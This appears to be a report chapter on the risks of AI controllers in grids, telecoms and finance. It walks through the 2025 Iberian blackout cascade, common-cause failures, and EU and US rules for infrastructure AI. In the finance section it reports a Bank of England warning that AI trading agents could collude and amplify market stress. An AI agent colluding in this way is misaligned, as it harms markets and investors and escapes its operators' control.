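| Electricity grid | Strong: voltage, frequency, power flows and thousands of protective devices all affect one another. | Strong: a disturbance can spread within seconds, and operators can't pause the grid. |
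| Packet routing | Strong: separate networks react to one another, and many services depend on a few shared ones. | Mixed: computers can resend lost packets and routers can use other paths, but a bad file can reach a whole network within minutes. |
| Trading | Strong: programs react to one another's orders, and trouble in futures can spread to shares and funds. | Strong while markets are open, but an exchange can stop trading. |

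Perrow gave no scale for either condition, so these ratings are judgements. Grids rate worst because they have no equivalent of resending a packet or halting a market. Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own. AWS, for example, ran several copies of one program in case any failed, and its October 2025 outage began when two of them interfered with each other.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

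Just after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, a total blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation of those findings, calls the event the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

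Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both:

net reactive power produced = aV² − bI²

Here V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 100 units and absorbs 100. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 25 units and has a surplus of 75. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

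Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb 10 at 50 MW, and none after disconnecting. Losing such a plant raised the voltage because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and because the lines that had carried its electricity became less loaded.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the final report in detail. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a set of slides by a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains how each step of the blackout led to the next.

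1. From 12:03 to 12:08 pm, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung up and down about 0.63 times a second. The investigators traced this to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at one solar plant.
2. From 12:19 to 12:22 there was a slower swing, about once every five seconds, between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe.
3. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting ten high-voltage lines. Each line then carried less power, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings.
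4. At 12:32:00 the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts (kV), which was normal. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants accounted for another 208 MW, for reasons that investigators couldn't establish. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched themselves off.
5. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation.
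6. At 12:33:16 solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW.
7. Within the next two seconds, wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW.
8. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The frequency was dropping, so automatic defences cut off customers to restore the balance. This left the lines even less loaded and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected.
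9. Between 12:33:20 and 12:33:24 the links to Morocco and France disconnected. By 12:33:29 the blackout was complete. Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

A simple formula shows why the losses didn't level off. Suppose that each megawatt lost raises the voltage enough to disconnect another g megawatts. If g is below 1, the losses add up to

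total loss = first loss / (1 − g)

If each round of losses had been half the size of the one before (g = 0.5), the 355 MW lost near Granada would have grown to a total of 710 MW. With g at 0.9, the total would have been 3,550 MW. With g at 1 or above, losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. The three main losses in Spain were 355, 727 and 928 MW, each larger than the one before, although they did not correspond exactly to rounds of a single chain reaction.

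### Local rules that made things worse together

Many parts of the system worked as intended. The operators calmed the swings with a procedure that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output. The automatic defences also worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage.

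Other parts did not meet the rules. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. The main grid was at only 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Several conventional power stations controlled voltage less than they should have and faced no financial penalty for it. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened cases against the grid operator and several power companies. The blackout is therefore only partly an example of Perrow's idea, and better compliance might have prevented it.

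The rules also left almost no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain let its main grid reach 435 kV, although the usual European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

ENTSO-E's chart of causes includes no AI system. The devices that disconnected the plants followed fixed rules, such as "disconnect if the voltage here is too high". Such a rule protects one plant's equipment with little harm to the grid, but when thousands of plants follow it at once, each disconnection pushes the others closer to their limits. Learned controllers could have the same problem. If developers train a plant's controller in a simulator where the other plants never react, the controller can't learn what happens when they all disconnect together.

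Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations that morning, the grid also met the N-1 rule, the usual safety check that it can survive the loss of any one element. A safety shield for a learned controller could make the same calculation and the same mistake, unless its simulator included the voltage at which each plant would disconnect. Nobody had a complete record of those settings. Local network companies couldn't see the output of small solar installations in real time, and Bialek says that the causes of many disconnections are still unknown.

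More automation is part of the remedy. Shunt reactors could have absorbed much of the excess reactive power, but Spanish operators switched them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel recommends switching them automatically. It also wants generators to respond to the voltage itself, so that they counteract a rise instead of adding to it. Its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the blackout. Adding heavy rotating machines, which slow changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

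### From electricity to phones, trains and shops

Trains and metros stopped, and traffic lights went out. Hours later, DW (2025) reported that 11 trains were still stranded in Spain with passengers on board.

Internet traffic fell by about 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain during the Iberian power outage, and backup power at important telecom sites soon ran out, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos*. The effect on customers depended on their phone company. Kehoe's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025) found that strong backup power greatly reduced the effects for one mobile operator in Portugal, while another with little backup suffered a widespread collapse. Outages also varied in size and length between Spanish operators, according to Kehoe's *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025). All these companies lost the same power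 supply, so the differences came largely from their own preparations.

Payments show a similar contrast. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), an article from Spain's central bank, found that retail payments fell sharply, mainly because businesses without backup systems couldn't make sales, while Spain's central financial infrastructure kept working. PISM, a Polish research institute, describes the banking system less precisely as paralysed in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*.

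The telephone failures then made it harder to restore power. To restart a grid, engineers in many places have to agree on which plants, lines and districts to connect next. Power Magazine reports that the grid operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of local network companies and power stations failed, which slowed the restoration. The panel recommends that these companies and stations be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without relying on the grid or public telephone networks.

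### Why a backup may not help

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once for one shared reason. Suppose a company has a main controller and a backup, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each controller's failures has a cause that disables both:

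chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is each controller's chance of failing. If β is a tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the chance that both controllers fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two controllers fail | All of three controllers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
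| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

When a tenth of failures come from causes the controllers share, a third controller adds almost no reliability. The company would do better to remove those causes.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Two controllers from the same vendor can receive the same faulty update, and two that learned from the same records can be equally unprepared for an unusual storm. Even controllers from different vendors may run in the same cloud data centre or use the same weather forecast. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup alarm server took over the stalled program from the main server and soon failed too. In July 2024, a flawed update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted banking and payment services at separate businesses that were all its customers.

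A backup from another developer can be worth having even if it is less reliable. If it fails twice as often as the main controller but shares none of its causes of failure, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.002, or one in 500,000, which is 50 times lower than for the similar pair. The real gain would be smaller, because some situations are hard for every controller.

Common causes also matter when the systems belong to different companies. Suppose 100 grid companies each have a controller that fails on one day in 1,000. Together they should expect about 37 failures a year. If the failures are independent, most will happen on separate days, and neighbouring companies can usually help. If all 100 use the same model and it fails in the same conditions everywhere, every controller fails on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average. Each company's failure rate is the same in both cases,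 so a company can't tell from its own records which situation it is in.

### Similar models in finance

Trading firms that use similar models can cause harm even when no model is faulty. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each would lower the price by 1% by selling. If their models disagree and only two funds sell, the price falls by 2%. If all ten models recommend selling, the price falls by 10%, which may cause other investors to sell, even though selling may be the right decision for each fund.

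The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways firms could end up with similar models. They might use the same few open-source or purchased models, train their own on the same data, or arrive at similar designs independently. They could then build up similar positions and all have to sell in a crisis. In an IMF consultation on generative AI, participants named herding and market concentration as a risk more often than any other. The consultation recorded the concerns of people in the industry and did not measure how similar their models are.

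In lending too, if many banks relied on the same flawed AI component, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too much to the same kind of borrower. The Bank of England compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms mispriced risk together, though AI was not the cause.

It also gives reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden fall in prices, so fewer would have to sell in a hurry. Fund managers could also use AI to customise investments more, which would make customers' holdings less alike. Nobody yet knows whether AI will make markets safer or riskier overall.

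Regulators have little data to settle the question. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members and received 28 responses, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Most of the authorities collect data on how firms use AI, but only a few collect any on whether AI makes firms trade alike. Fewer than half collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often. Authorities also find it hard to separate the effect of AI from other reasons firms trade in the same direction.

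Counting the firms that use AI wouldn't show whether they would trade alike, because two firms can use the same model differently or make the same trades with separate models. A more useful test would give many firms' models the same imaginary crisis and compare their trades. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank is working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd. She also wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present a systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly.

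The Bank returned to the subject in November 2026, when its Financial Policy Committee examined how automated decisions could affect markets if many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The shortage of data is a good reason to treat these warnings as neither established nor disproved.

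### AI needs the grid, and the grid uses AI

Data centres need electricity and water, and telecom networks to carry their data, while the companies that run electricity and telecom networks are starting to rely on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out this mutual dependence in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and expect AI to leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

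Most operators in the International Energy Agency's survey did not yet use AI in daily operations, so the claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid is ahead of the evidence for most grids. Operators who lose an AI demand forecast can usually manage with an older method. Dependence on AI becomes dangerous if a company can no longer run its grid without it.

Suppose a grid company runs its controller in a distant data centre, and a blackout cuts power to both the data centre and the telecom equipment that connects it to the grid. The data centre has generators, but the telecom equipment has batteries for only four hours. If restoring the grid takes 16 hours, as it did in parts of Spain, the company cannot reach its controller for the last 12. Engineers would then be restarting the grid by hand, possibly for the first time.

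After a blackout, the controller, its measurements and its communications may all depend on the electricity that the company is trying to restore. The company should check for this dependence before a blackout happens. Keeping the controller in the company's own building, with its own power supply, would avoid most of this problem. So would a simple fallback that works without a network connection, provided that staff practise using it.

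### Limits on how far failures spread

The Iberian blackout also shows that large failures can be contained. Protective devices cut the links to France, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. France lost about 7 MW of demand, and one nuclear power station disconnected. Markets also have ways to contain failures, including trading halts like the one that interrupted the flash crash of 2010.

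Cutting every link between grids would stop some failures from spreading but make others last longer. Portugal had no generator disconnections in the first 78 seconds and already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, but the trouble in Spain still brought down its grid. Power from France and Morocco then helped restart Spain's grid, alongside power stations inside Spain that could start without outside electricity. Where a region failed to restart by itself, engineers restored its supply from neighbouring zones.

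Deliberate attacks have caused far less disruption so far. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $140 of damage each. It is also around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

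If all 50 million people affected by the Iberian blackout had gone without power for the full 16 hours, the total would have been about 33 million person-days. Many got their power back sooner, so the true figure is lower. Even so, this accident probably caused hundreds of times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid. GovAI's scenario would cause at least 20 times as much disruption as the blackout did.

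GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make an attack causing $100 billion of damage possible. The main difficulty is organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI therefore considers this scenario a poor trigger for expensive precautions aimed at it alone. An attack causing $10 billion of damage looks considerably easier, and may be a better guide to when precautions are necessary.

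That reassurance depends partly on the targets being separate. If hundreds of power stations and substations used the same controller and installed updates from one supplier, an attacker who broke into the supplier might reach them all at once. An accidental error in an update might also affect them all. Grid companies can reduce this risk by using different suppliers, or at least by installing each update at a few sites first.

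## Laws and standards for AI in critical infrastructure

A grid company that wants a learned controller to act by itself faces different rules in Europe and in the United States. The European Union has a binding law on AI that names electricity supply. The United States has binding reliability rules for grid companies, whatever software they use, and voluntary advice about AI. None of these rules is aimed mainly at learned controllers, so it takes some work to find out which ones they cover.

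### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category is AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Share trading isn't in this category, and trading programs have separate rules such as RTS 6.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A system qualifies if its provider (usually the company that develops it) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or automation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

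That last condition matters most for controllers. A program that cuts the cost of running a grid is an optimisation tool, but a bad enough mistake could cause a blackout, which would endanger people. Whether the Act covers the program depends on how directly the mistake must lead to the harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft treats an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity".

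The table gives some examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for companies.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Predicts the load on a data network, or optimises the network | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand, while other systems handle safety | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No |
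| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a data centre | Yes |

By these examples, learned traffic engineering on the internet would be outside the category. Cloudflare's bot detector would be too if it counts as a cybersecurity tool, because the Commission also excludes those.

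Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts one tool that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk, and excludes another because a human operator checks its findings. But an operator would normally check the first tool's findings too, since that tool supports decisions rather than making them.

The Commission's case for excluding outage warnings is also incomplete. It rightly argues that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but a missing warning can let one happen, as at FirstEnergy in 2003. The exclusion is reasonable only if operators have other ways to notice the problem, which the Commission assumes they do.

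### What the Act requires and who checks

The main duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider and on its deployer, the organisation that uses it. A grid company that builds and uses its own controller is both provider and deployer.

| Stage | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the risks, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance | Provider |
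| Before use | Document the system, and design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | Provider |
| In operation | Keep the system's automatic logs, normally for at least six months | Provider and deployer |
| In operation | Assign competent, trained people to supervise the system, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous | Deployer |
| After a serious incident | Report it to the authorities | Mainly the provider |

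The Act lets the provider choose the probability thresholds, so it sets no fixed failure rate like the one Tegmark wants for dangerous tools. Its requirement that people be able to stop the system helps only where they have time to react.

Providers of infrastructure systems carry out the pre-release check themselves, and no outside body has to approve the result. National authorities can investigate later, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Self-assessment is a weak safeguard against honest mistakes, as Knight Capital's review of its own trading controls showed.

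These duties apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the EU originally planned. According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Engineers have good reason to count it as one, because retraining can change every parameter.

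### Would the Act cover Swissgrid's software?

Switzerland isn't in the EU, but a grid operator in a member state could use software like the Optimizer Autopilot. Four questions decide whether it would be high-risk:

1. **Is it AI?** Yes. The forecast is learned, and the amended Act's list of AI types also includes systems based on search and optimisation.
2. **Is its user a critical entity?** Almost certainly, if the user runs a national transmission grid.
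3. **Is it meant to protect people or property?** Probably not. Balancing a grid does prevent blackouts, but Swissgrid automated the job to save money and relieve its staff.
4. **Would its failure endanger people?** This is the hardest question. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect the grid's stability, but excludes the forecasting system in its example because it sees no direct link to harm.

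The Autopilot differs from that example because it acts on its forecasts. Elsewhere, the Commission includes a system that adjusts traffic lights but excludes one that only analyses traffic flow, partly because that system doesn't trigger changes in traffic management. However, the fast reserve can cover the Autopilot's ordinary errors, so most of its mistakes only cost money.

The Autopilot would therefore probably fall outside the category, though a court could decide otherwise. A controller that opened power lines by itself would have a weaker claim to be exempt, because a single mistake can cut off a town's power.

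The Act can also treat a safety device more strictly than the controller it monitors. If a company used a learned safety shield to block dangerous switching, the shield would be a safety component because of its purpose, while the controller might count only as optimisation. This gives companies a reason to keep safety functions separate from the controller, which is also good engineering.

### Binding rules and advice in the United States

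The binding rules for the US grid are NERC's reliability standards, which the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves and can enforce with fines. They apply to a company's tasks, whatever software performs them. For example, transmission operators have to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They also need a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. A company that gave these tasks to a machine-learning system would still be responsible for the result, but rules of this kind don't specify how the company should test a neural network.

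NERC also published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. The paper is advisory, so NERC can't fine a company for ignoring it.

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. It covers AI in any system that controls physical equipment, and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

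The agencies want companies to ask, before deploying AI, whether an established method would do the job without it. If not, a company should test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then on the live system. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so buyers should have suppliers disclose it in the contract and specify when the operator can turn it off.

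Once the AI is in operation, companies should log its inputs and outputs, set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and make sure that staff can still work by hand. They should also compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, because most alarms can be false when faults are rare, as in the earlier example of dangerous days on a grid.

The agencies prefer arrangements that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. This works well for forecasting and maintenance, but an AI controller in a closed loop has to send instructions back to the network.

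For closed loops, the guidance advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also notes that current international standards for AI mostly suit ordinary computer systems rather than industrial equipment.

The guidance is voluntary, so nobody checks whether companies follow it. The same is true of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA recommends to companies that decide to use AI.

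### Frontier-AI laws don't reach small controllers

Several US states have passed binding AI laws, but these cover general-purpose models rather than narrow AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the law, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

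Suppose a grid controller has a million parameters and trains on a billion practice decisions. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each decision, training takes

6 × 1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 6 × 10¹⁵ calculations

California's threshold is about 17 billion times higher. Even a far larger controller would fall outside the definition, because it does only one job. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also target large developers of frontier models. Illinois will require those developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, a stronger check than the EU's self-assessment for infrastructure AI.

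These laws could still help protect a grid from attackers who use a general model. But they apply to systems based on size and generality, regardless of what a system is connected to, so they don't cover a small controller that could black out a city, even if its developer tested it badly.

### A bright line between kinds of AI

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a rule for where AI may act by itself. The paper comes from a working group of industrial suppliers and other experts, hosted by the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, and isn't an official position of the alliance's parent body, the International Society of Automation. The group wants regulators to distinguish generative AI, such as language models, from other machine learning.

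| How critical the controlled system is | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: a fault could cause a cascading outage | Advises, and a person decides | May act by itself |
| Medium | Advises, and a person decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The group's reason is that generative AI can respond differently to the same input, while machine learning can be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Engineers can test a deterministic system more thoroughly, and faults they can reproduce are easier to find and fix.

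But determinism is a poor test of safety. A network with fixed parameters may give the same wrong answer every time, and an attacker can exploit that. The Go program KataGo isn't generative AI in this sense, yet one strategy beats it repeatedly. Determinism doesn't make a system testable either, because a controller that takes in thousands of numbers has far more possible inputs than anyone can try.

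The briefing illustrates the problem with an invented incident in which an ordinary machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power a charging station for electric cars can safely draw. An operator follows the advice, and the power line feeding the station overloads and disconnects. This happens even though the system is of a permitted type and a person made the decision. The group proposes checking the forecast against live grid data, which would work equally well for generative AI.

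The criteria also conflict on balancing. The table allows machine learning to act by itself even in the most critical systems, but elsewhere the group writes that regulators should restrict AI that affects the balance of supply and demand. Software like Swissgrid's would therefore be acceptable under the table but restricted under the other criterion. CISA's advice is stricter than the table, because it recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop for all machine learning.

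The group describes a better idea in its account of older digital equipment. When complex devices had too much code to verify, engineers enclosed some of the most important ones in a simple logic device that they could test completely. This device is a safety shield, and it limits the harm from either kind of AI, so no one has to decide which kind is trustworthy.

### The cost of waiting

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues call on US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to build resilience into infrastructure AI now, using practices that have made other new technologies safer. They say this is urgent mainly because changing course will become difficult and very expensive once companies have built AI into their core operations. The EU's exemption for existing systems illustrates the problem, because it covers the systems that would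 be most expensive to change.

Strict rules also have a drawback, because a tool awaiting approval can't prevent an outage. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. In Europe, more than 110 businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. But a lack of rules can also cause delay. The ISA working group reports that companies hesitate to invest because regulators have given them so little guidance.

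Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a review is to find something serious. Suppose a region has a major blackout once in 20 years on average, and a new controller would halve that rate. Delaying a good controller by two years costs

2 × (1/20 − 1/40) = 0.05 blackouts

Now suppose the controller has a hidden fault that would raise the rate to one blackout in five years, and that it would run for five years before anyone found out. Using it would add

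5 × (1/5 − 1/20) = 0.75 blackouts

If a two-year review always finds such a fault, it prevents more blackouts than the delay causes whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 16. When a tool only advises operators, they can reject some of its bad advice. If that reduces the added harm to 0.1 blackouts, the review is worth the delay only when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 3.

This supports strict review for closed-loop control and lighter rules for advisory tools. The objection about delay is then much weaker, because the tools ERCOT describes are decision support. The EU's draft leaves many such tools out of the high-risk category, and CISA's advice on active control doesn't apply to them. A company can also use a new controller just to make recommendations during the review, which brings some of the benefit early and gives the reviewers evidence from the real grid.
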